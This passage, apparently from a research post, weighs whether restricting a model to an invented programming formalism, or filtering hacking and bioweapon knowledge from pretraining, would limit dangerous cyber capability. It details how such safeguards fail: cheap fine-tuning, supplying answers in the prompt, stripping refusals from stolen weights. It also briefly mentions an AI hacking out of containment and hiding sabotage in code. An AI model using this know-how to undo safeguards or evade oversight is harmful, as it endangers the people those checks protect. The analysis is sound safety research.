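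Suppose there are only two languages, equally likely at the start. Language A produces the letter "x" 90% of the time and language B produces it 50% of the time. Before any letters appear, the best estimate for "x" is 70%. The probability of "xx" is 0.81 under A and 0.25 under B, so seeing "xx" raises the probability of A from 50% to about 76%. The new estimate for "x" is 0.764 × 90% + 0.236 × 50%, or about 81%. Training pushes the real model's predictions towards the same answer, although the model doesn't carry out this calculation over every possible language.

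Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then froze the model's weights and gave it real data, so it could learn only from the context. For source code, they used Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many programming languages. They scored the model in bits per byte, the average number of bits each byte would take up, instead of the usual eight, if the model's predictions were used to compress the file.

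| Method | Bits per byte on source code |
|---|---|
| Predicting from the previous byte only | 3.76 |
| gzip | 2.40 |
| PPMd, a stronger compression program | 1.82 |
| Prior-Fitted Language Model | 1.54 |

The comparison is fair because none of these methods starts with any information about code. The model needed 15% fewer bits than PPMd, averaged over stretches of about half a million bytes. It can evidently learn many of the patterns in code from the input alone.

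But the model also beat the compression programs on piano music, proteins, DNA and recorded speech. It is good at finding patterns in general, and the result is no evidence that it understands what a program does. Noticing indentation, common keywords and repeated names may be enough to predict code well. Nobody tested whether the model could write a program, and it would have had no way to understand a request for one.

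The result shows that a model can learn Python's surface patterns from a long prompt even with no Python in its training data, so in-context learning could weaken the restriction. A restricted model that could also read English and solve problems in its own formalism would have much more knowledge to draw on.

### A complete programming language

Brackets, lists and random machines lack most of the features of a programming language. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to one, a variant of Brainfuck that can in principle express any computation. The variant adds ten commands to Brainfuck's eight, and every string of commands is a valid program.

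Two models, a generator and a learner, start from random weights and train together. The generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so the learner sees a sequence starting 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. The generator's reward depends on how well the output builds on what the learner has recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because random noise is hard to predict but contains nothing to learn.

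The learner became steadily better at predicting real text, code, images and music during training, without training on any of them. It improved much faster than a model that learned from the output of random programs. But for text and code, a third method did better still, using sequences from randomly generated grammars, which have nested structure like that of sentences and programs. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters.

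So a simpler system prepared the learner better for predicting real code than data generated by a complete programming language did. This is only weak evidence that a restricted model would transfer little to Python, because the learner saw the programs' output, such as `1, 3, 5, 7, 9`, but never their source code, such as `+[.++]`. It therefore had no chance to learn from source code how programs work.

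The generator is more like a restricted model because it learned to write programs in an unfamiliar language without seeing any other code. After a few hundred rounds, it was producing the Fibonacci sequence. Cowsik and colleagues report transfer to real data only for the learner. Training the generator and an untrained model of the same size on Python would show which learns faster. But the generator has never had to write a program for a task someone else set, so a restricted model that did useful work would probably have more skill to transfer.

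## Hacking skill and attempts to remove it from training

Knowing Python isn't enough to make a model dangerous, because breaking into a computer system also takes other skills. If a developer could remove only those skills, the model could keep working with ordinary code and the restriction would be unnecessary. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous subjects from training in this way, but mostly in biology and medicine rather than hacking.

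These models trained on ordinary text, usually including ordinary code, and the researchers left out one subject for some of them. The evidence therefore doesn't cover transfer from an unfamiliar language to a mainstream one. It matters for the restriction because it suggests how closely hacking skill is tied to programming skill.

### What hacking consists of

An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then write an exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw). Epoch AI, a research group, treats these as separate abilities. Both draw on reasoning about programs, knowledge of languages and machines, knowledge of particular systems, and persistence.

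Reasoning about programs means working out what a program will do, especially with inputs its author didn't expect. Someone fixing bugs and someone trying to break into the program would both find the vowel counter's mistake with "Apple" by asking which inputs the author forgot.

Many security flaws come from details of a language or machine. In C and C++, programs handle memory directly, and most whole numbers have a fixed size, so they can overflow and wrap round, as a Brainfuck cell does when it goes from 255 to 0. Python checks memory automatically and lets whole numbers grow as large as needed. A model trained only on languages like Python might not look for overflows.

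Knowledge of a particular system, such as a browser or operating system, includes how it works and what flaws people have found in it. Much of this is factual, and some of it is in the source code, which an attacker can often read.

Persistence matters because attacks take many steps and most ideas fail. The attacker has to keep trying, remember what didn't work, and use the result of one step in the next.

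*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. To find it, the model had to follow how OpenBSD keeps its records, know how fixed-size numbers behave, and notice that two conditions that look incompatible could both be true. Anthropic ran the search about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and the runs also produced several dozen other findings.

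The restriction would keep the model from learning ordinary languages and much about particular systems. The model would still learn the reasoning, because it can't do useful programming in any formalism without it. Its persistence would depend on whether the developer trained it as an agent.

### Better at coding and better at hacking

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made it better at both fixing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

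Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute support the claim that the model improved a great deal. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. The Institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The table combines the Institute's results with Anthropic's and compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

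| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Open-source targets it took full control of | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

The size of the improvement depends on the test. The number of Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold, while the average number of steps rose by less than half. One likely reason is that an exploit works only if every part of it does. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%. A general gain in reliability could therefore turn a model that almost never writes a working exploit into one that often does, without any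 new knowledge of hacking.

The same arithmetic could make the restriction more effective. A model that made a few more mistakes per step in unfamiliar software would fail at most long tasks, unless it could notice and correct them. The Institute found that models can notice and correct some mistakes if they have enough time. The models kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the Institute expects a higher limit would have helped further.

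The Institute also tests individual skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

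A newer version of Mythos has since completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, after the first version had failed it, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that the Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that estimate too.

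All this fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't prove it, because new models tend to improve at everything. They may be larger, have read more about security along with every other subject, and be able to work for longer as agents. A model that wasn't trained to hack may also still have read about security in its pretraining data. Separating these causes would require two models trained identically except that one never saw text about security.

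### Better at coding but not at hacking

The best model at coding isn't always the best at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 set records on coding and knowledge-work evaluations but remained behind another model, Mythos 5, on cybersecurity tasks. This comparison doesn't show what caused the gap.

Anthropic had tried to create such a gap in Claude Opus 4.7, released the week after the Mythos announcement. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means reducing them more than its other abilities. The Opus 4.7 announcement doesn't give the method or any measurement of its effect.

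The intervention may have partly worked. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), judged the two models' hacking ability to be similar. But we don't know how well Opus 4.7 would have hacked without the intervention. Its coding gains may have been of a kind that doesn't help much with hacking.

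In addition to this method, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a system that detects and blocks requests for prohibited or high-risk hacking, and set up a programme through which security professionals could apply to use the model for legitimate work. The next version, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better than 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber tests with the safeguards off, and about equal with them on. It was still far behind Mythos Preview. At least part of the protection for these models therefore came from blocking requests, which doesn't help once someone has a copy of the weights.

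### Flaws in different languages

Whether a model that learned to find flaws in an invented formalism would also find them in C probably depends on the kind of flaw. A missing check of a user's permission is the same fault in any language, but a memory error can only occur where a program can access memory directly.

Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for memory errors. Critical software such as operating systems and browsers is largely written in C and C++, and an automatic tool can confirm that a memory error is real. They used this tool to check 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported, and all 112 were real.

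Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a program written in a language that normally prevents such errors, but it couldn't turn the error into a working exploit. These languages usually have a way to switch off the protection. Rust has a keyword for it, and even Python has a module that gives direct access to memory.

These findings show that one model can recognise similar flaws in different settings, but they don't measure transfer, since Mythos Preview was presumably trained on plenty of code in all the languages involved. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train a model to find flaws in one language and test it in another that was absent from its training data.

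Wu and colleagues' model learned to judge whether a program solves a problem, and some of that skill transferred to other languages. But the task was to find ordinary mistakes in contest programs, which are much shorter than a browser.

### Removing documents about biological threats

The clearest results on removing a subject from training come from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological threats.

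They had another model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and it cleared about half of them.

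O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on the four-choice questions by always picking the longest answer. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, common sense and reading. None of these tests involved writing programs.

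The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models remained resistant throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the researchers had removed. Earlier protections, added after pretraining, had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the older protections.

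But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the pretraining data, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two graphics processors. As a share of pretraining data, Olmedo used roughly nine times as much to teach talkie to repair software. The comparison is rough because the tasks are so different, but it suggests that an attacker with a moderate budget could go well beyond what O'Brien and colleagues tried. They say that 10,000 steps isn't much, and that getting good data may be the harder part for an attacker. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

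The filter also failed completely when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The filtered models could use the passage about as well as the unfiltered model could. Adding a second protection, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, prevented this. But none of the defenses tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

Filtering doesn't always remove so much. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, while its useful abilities remained.

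### Removing single words

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can still miss harmful passages elsewhere. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual medical tokens. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They either replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker or left them in the text but didn't train the model to predict them.

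Replacing tokens was far more effective than removing documents. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their written answers to health questions were correct ten times less often according to one part of the paper, and up to twenty times less often according to another.

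Token filtering hardly changed scores outside biology and medicine, but it slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. The subject closest to hacking is programming, the ability a developer would least want to damage.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning it took to fully restore a model's medical knowledge. They compared filtering with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a particular ability. Among the largest models, those trained on data with tokens replaced needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as the unlearned model, but those trained with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grows as models get bigger, but larger models also need less fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining.

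Token filtering could help apply the restriction. Rathi and Radford point out that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents, much as the single-language models of Athiwaratkun and colleagues seem to have learned from stray code. A token filter could remove a Python snippet from a web page and keep the English around it, but the filter would have to be very accurate. In the medical experiments, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective. A more aggressive filter could partly make up for this, but it would also remove more harmless text.

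### Removing security papers and keeping the code

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) treated four subjects as removable: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and code in Lisp, a family of programming languages that stood in for a company's private code. Everything else went into the core data, including 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages. Each removable subject had only about 40 million tokens.

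As well as filtering, they tested a method of their own called GRAM, which puts each subject in a separate part of the model:

1. Add a small module for each removable subject to every layer of the model.
2. When the model reads a security paper, switch on the security module and always update it, but update the rest of the model only half the time.
3. When the model reads ordinary text, update the rest of the model, and occasionally switch on a random module so that the model works with or without it.
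4. After training, delete the module for any subject the model shouldn't know.

One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of subjects, which would otherwise require training 16 separate models on filtered data. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its public models, and Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary.

They measured each model by its compute ratio. If a model scores 0.8 on a subject, it predicts text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model did after 80% of its training. They first tested the method on children's stories, with topics such as alien encounters as the removable subjects. These are the average ratios:

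| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models still scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data, because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories. Fine-tuning then closed much of the remaining gap. Filtering out hacking has the same problem if hacking has as much in common with the rest of programming.

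Roland and colleagues tested real subjects by training models with up to 5 billion parameters to keep virology but lose cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model on the removed subjects, and fine-tuning restored less of what they had lost. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while large models also learn the details of each subject, which they need relevant text to learn.

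This test used very light fine-tuning, about half a million tokens per subject for every size of model. That is a smaller share of a large model's training, which partly explains why large models seemed to resist it better. It also explains why the trend looks different from the one Rathi and Radford found, since they fine-tuned until the model had fully recovered. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore even a filtered model.

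Labeling mistakes made filtering much less effective. When half of the training data had no labels, the filtered model scored 0.85 on the removed subjects and GRAM scored 0.60. This would matter for hacking, because discussions of security flaws appear throughout ordinary software projects and forums, often without labels.

The experiment measured how well the models predicted academic papers on security, networking and operating systems, and averaged the results with those for other subjects, so it doesn't show whether the models were worse at hacking. A model could predict such papers badly and still be good at finding bugs, which it could have learned from the code in the core data. The filter also removed papers on networking and operating systems that a programmer might need. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability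 from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

The Lisp part of the experiment tests transfer between programming languages in the usual direction by measuring how well a model predicts Lisp after training on mainstream code.

### Why hacking may be harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Much of biology fits the first description, because nobody can work out how a certain virus behaves by reasoning alone.

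Hacking involves some knowledge like this, such as the flaws in a particular version of a program. But finding a new flaw is mostly a kind of debugging, and a model can learn to debug from the bug reports, tests and corrected code in any large software project. Rathi and Radford warn that their classifier finds text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the skill. An ordinary bug fix in a C program might teach a model more about memory errors than a paper on computer security, and a security filter would probably leave the fix in the training data.

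The open-book problem is also worse for software. Some biology questions can't be answered without the right paper, and a developer can try to keep that paper from the model. But someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program usually gives it the program. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could read the source code, run the program and check its guesses, so it had access to most of the facts it needed about that program.

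An attacker would also find it easier to make training data for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the cost of expert biology data will slow attackers down, and a computer can't check whether a new claim about a pathogen is true. But it can check whether a program crashes, so anyone with a model that occasionally finds a real flaw could collect its successes automatically and train on them, much as Cassano and colleagues did with translated programs that passed their tests.

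The ability to write exploits may be easier to filter out of training than the ability to find flaws, because it depends on specialised techniques that ordinary programmers rarely use and that probably appear in fewer documents. Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them, so a model can have one ability without much of the other. But if Anthropic's explanation is right, Mythos Preview closed most of that gap through general improvements. In that case, Opus 4.6 may have lacked reliability more than knowledge, and filtering out security text would not have stopped a more reliable model from writing exploits.

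## Would an unfamiliar formalism limit dangerous capability? The arguments

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to show a model code only in an unfamiliar formalism. A 2024 proposal was to train a research model only on text translated into Sumerian, and a reader asked what would happen when the model had to write code.

Some related proposals would withhold knowledge of computers or the real world from the model. *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* would raise an AI in a simulated world without computers or programming, partly to make it less likely to hack its way out. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* would train models on an invented world and give them facts about the real one only when a task requires them. *Retro game environment as AGI containment security* would instead confine the model to 1980s-style hardware, where its knowledge,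 left intact, should be of little use.

The restriction is harder to get right, because the developer wants a model that programs well. Whether it can work depends on how much of a dangerous skill is general programming ability and how much is knowledge of particular languages and systems.

### The case that it does almost nothing

On this view, most programming skill doesn't depend on the language, and Python is just one notation for it. Willison (2025) argues that the essentials of many languages, with examples, fit into a few thousand tokens, and that a model given this text and a compiler should write the language very well. The results for Cangjie and Idris mostly support this, at least for models that already knew other languages.

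Hacking ability also seems to come from general skill, if Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is right. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which accepts that account, reports that the model scored 57.2 on the ExploitBench test, against 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. If hacking ability is a by-product of programming skill, a developer who makes the restricted model more useful also makes it more dangerous.

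The best reply is that Mythos Preview presumably acquired both its general skill and its knowledge of C, browsers and operating systems from huge amounts of mainstream code. We can't infer from its success what the general skill could do without that knowledge. A few thousand tokens can cover the rules of a language, but not the libraries and systems that its programs work with.

### The case that it would work

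Breaking into a real system requires knowing many details that nobody could deduce. An attacker may need to know how a network protocol lays out its messages, or what protections an operating system applies to memory. People chose these details, often arbitrarily, so a model has to read about them somewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that large training datasets have made AI particularly good at tasks such as finding flaws in public code. It also warns that results from tests where models can read the source code don't reliably carry over to systems whose code attackers can't see. In *Lean Software Scaling Laws*, Gwern expects skill in Python to transfer partly to languages such as Haskell. But an invented formalism would have none of Python's tools, conventions or documentation, and Gwern allows that such things may matter more to coding agents than a language's design.

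Some evidence from biology suggests that general improvement doesn't make up for missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. When predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones, but for viral proteins they gained only about 36% as much. That figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

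However, unlike these protein models, a coding agent can read a manual and test its guesses, so an attacker could supply many of the missing details.

The restriction might also not keep the details out of the training data. The easiest way to get enough code in the formalism is to translate existing projects. A translated copy of Linux's network code would still show how Linux handles each kind of message, including any bugs, so a model could learn a lot about Linux without seeing any C. The developer could commission new programs instead, but would struggle to match the variety of millions of real projects.

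### The case for buying time

A safeguard can be useful even if someone can eventually undo it. If undoing it takes money, expertise and months of work, some attackers will give up, and defenders will have longer to fix their software.

Filtering has been cheap to undo where researchers have worked out the cost. In the protein study, further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79, and smaller models cost less. The researchers also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments would cost about $50, so the filter in those experiments has withstood only a very cheap attack.

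We can use the same prices to estimate what it would cost to teach a restricted model Python. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The protein researchers assume that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed, which comes to about $3.30 per 10^18 calculations. The first row is their most expensive case, and the other rows are estimates.

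| Model being trained further | Tokens | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | up to $79 |
| Model of talkie's size, 13 billion parameters | 1.4 billion | about $360 |
| Model of talkie's size, 13 billion parameters | 100 billion | about $26,000 |
| Larger model, 100 billion parameters | 100 billion | about $200,000 |
| Larger model, 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion | about $2 million |

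The second row is roughly what Olmedo used to teach talkie to make a few successful repairs. Nobody knows how much training a restricted model would need to become a good Python programmer. If it needed 100 billion tokens or more, the cost could stop an individual but not a government or a rich criminal group. The estimates leave out the cost of staff and failed attempts, but the Python code would be free.

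These costs matter only to someone who can train the model. People who use it through a company's website can't train it, so for them the restriction only has to withstand prompts. Anthropic says the usual protections, classifiers and refusal training, are hard to make robust without also making a model worse at harmless requests. If the model also lacked the dangerous skill, that would add a useful second layer of protection.

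The main objection to this case is that an attacker can use another model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary against a US export control on Anthropic's models, says that Chinese companies released comparable models in the same week. It accepts that an export control can gain time, but argues that "friction is not safety". "Comparable" may be too strong, since *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* gives one of those models, GLM-5.2, a score of only 21.4 on ExploitBench. The same source cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that, on cyber tasks, two Chinese models match US models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap is typical, restricting only the leading model might delay attackers by several months.

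The software that defenders most need to check is written in mainstream languages, so a restricted model would also be much less useful for a defensive scheme like Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview.

### What a compiler can carry across

A compiler is a program that translates other programs by fixed rules. The vowel counter in the made-up notation from the start needs only six replacements to become Python:

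| Made-up notation | Python |
|---|---|
| `count_vowels s {` | `def count_vowels(s):` |
| `0 -> n` | `n = 0` |
| `s >> c {` | `for c in s:` |
| `c ? "aeiou" {` | `if c in "aeiou":` |
| `n - 1 -> n` | `n = n + 1` |
| `n !` | `return n` |

Such a translation is possible between any two fully general languages, meaning languages that can express every computation a computer can carry out. To turn programs in language A into language B, someone writes an interpreter for A in B. Any A program, packaged with that interpreter, is then a B program that computes the same thing. In symbols:

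length in B ≤ length in A + c

Here c is roughly the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every program. A Brainfuck interpreter takes a few dozen lines of Python, so adding those lines turns even a million-character Brainfuck program into a Python program.

A fully general formalism therefore restricts the notation a model can use but not the computations it can express. However, a compiler can only translate programs that the model can write, so it won't help a model that doesn't know enough about Firefox to attack it.

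Attackers could also compile a C program into the formalism, ask the restricted model to find a flaw and write an exploit, and translate the exploit back. The compiled program would be hard to read, because compilers usually drop the comments and spell out every memory operation. The model would probably do worse on it than on code written directly in the formalism, but it might still find some flaws.

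How much this matters depends on the kind of language the model is restricted to. If it is an obscure real language such as Racket, an attacker may not need to translate anything, because Racket programs already run on ordinary computers.

An invented language with all of Python's abilities would rely on secrecy to limit dangerous capability. The developer needs an interpreter to test the model's programs, so a tool for running the language on ordinary hardware exists from the start. Customers also need some way to run the programs they pay for. Even if the manual stayed secret, someone with enough sample programs and their outputs might work out the rules.

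The strictest version leaves certain operations, such as network access, out of the language. Compiling a program can't add a network request that the program doesn't contain. But the language may still be able to calculate and print anything, and an exploit is often a carefully arranged input. A program could print that input, and a person could send it with an ordinary tool. To prevent this, the developer would have to limit the output as well, for example to a single number or a choice from a fixed list, which would rule out a lot of useful work.

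*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* starts from the related idea that one program can include all others, and argues that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Its argument is about containing any possible program, so a developer can still check that one small language has no network command.

### What the model must never meet

The developer would have to keep mainstream code out of the training data, including forum answers, manuals and textbooks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that the size of training datasets makes it difficult to be sure all the harmful material is gone. Code in its own block on a web page is easy to recognise, but a sentence explaining what Python's `len` does is harder to catch. Algorithm textbooks often use pseudocode, which mixes English with programming notation. Filtering it out would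 remove some of the clearest explanations of how to plan a program.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering made refusal training more effective. After they trained their models to refuse health questions, the model that had never seen medical words refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. A developer could similarly train a restricted model to refuse requests for Python. This might stop ordinary users from teaching it Python through prompts, but someone with the weights could remove the refusals with further training.

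After training, the developer would have to keep the model away from mainstream documentation and interpreters, which might teach it Python much as compiler messages helped GPT-5 with Idris. This is hard with a coding agent, because it usually works through a command line, which is itself a mainstream language and often has manuals installed on the same computer. The developer would need to build separate tools for searching, editing and testing in the formalism, and prevent customers from connecting the model to an ordinary computer.

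The restriction also works only if others cannot train the model further. The protein researchers conclude that filtering may need to be combined with control over access to either the models or the missing data. Controlling the data is conceivable for some dangerous viruses but not for Python, so the restriction would depend on keeping the weights secret. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* has the same weakness, and admits that a thief with the weights could show the model the real world.

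### The price

Translating the training code could take more computing than training on it. Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the translating model is as large as the model being trained, one attempt at translating every program takes about a third as much computing as training. Making 50 attempts per program, as Cassano and colleagues did for most of their languages, takes about 17 times as much computing as training. A better translator would need fewer attempts, but someone would still have to test the results.

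A conventional compiler could translate the code at almost no cost, but the result would be as hard to read as before, and the model would learn to write code like that.

Gwern describes a similar problem with Lean, a language for writing programs and proving them correct. Models are less good at Lean because little Lean code exists, and the obvious way to produce more is to have models write it. Someone has already rewritten zlib, a compression library, in Lean, but Gwern thinks models can't yet translate large projects with more complicated input and output on their own. An invented formalism would start with even less code than Lean.

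The finished model would have no existing libraries or tools to use, and couldn't readily repair a customer's Python project. Its revenue would have to come from new, self-contained work, which is a small part of what people use paid coding models for.

People would also find the model's work harder to check. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) points out that programmers who want to review a model's code have a good reason to choose a language they know. Few people would know an invented formalism, so mistakes or deliberate sabotage could more easily go unnoticed. The developer could translate the programs into Python for reviewers, but an attacker would want that translator too.

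Competitors probably wouldn't accept these costs voluntarily. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* predicts the same for its own proposal, because cutting corners is much cheaper. If only one company adopted the restriction, it would lose most of its coding customers to unrestricted models, and the public would gain little protection.

### Removing specific knowledge instead

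A developer could leave ordinary code in the training data and remove only material about attacks. *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes leaving out examples of particular flaws, exploit techniques, hacking tools and details of the protections attackers must get around. It calls this knowledge narrow and says that most legitimate users don't need it. It lists the code of likely targets, such as Linux's network software, as a more debatable case.

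A commenter objected that a model with no knowledge of security would write insecure programs, and that training on no code at all would at least avoid giving users programs that seem to work but are unsafe. The author replied that the model could still learn about common flaws and how to avoid them. Programmers don't need to know how to defeat an operating system's memory protections, because the compiler and operating system apply those protections automatically.

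The author's reply is persuasive about exploit techniques but less so about finding flaws, because knowing how to avoid a mistake also helps a model spot it in someone else's program. The author also expected it to be some time before models could look up the missing knowledge or work it out themselves, but coding agents can now do a good deal of both.

Removing specific knowledge has far fewer drawbacks than restricting a model to an unfamiliar formalism, since the model can still use existing libraries and serve existing customers, and people can still review its code. The restriction would remove more knowledge, including what a model learns about memory errors from ordinary bug fixes in C, which a security filter would probably miss. It is therefore most useful if dangerous hacking ability comes from ordinary mainstream code, which is also the code customers most want a model to understand.

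Developers could reduce this drawback by giving different users different models. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests offering a narrow model for software and cybersecurity when a general one would also be risky in fields such as biology. It says more research is needed on whether developers can limit a model this way and keep it useful. Roland and colleagues put each removable subject in its own module, so that a trusted customer could have a version that keeps the module. A developer could try this with mainstream code, but the Lisp module in that study covered only 0.25% of the training data, and mainstream code would be a far larger share.

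The developer could also train the model on the formalism first and add Python later for trusted customers. But if adding Python took little training, anyone who stole the weights could easily do it too.
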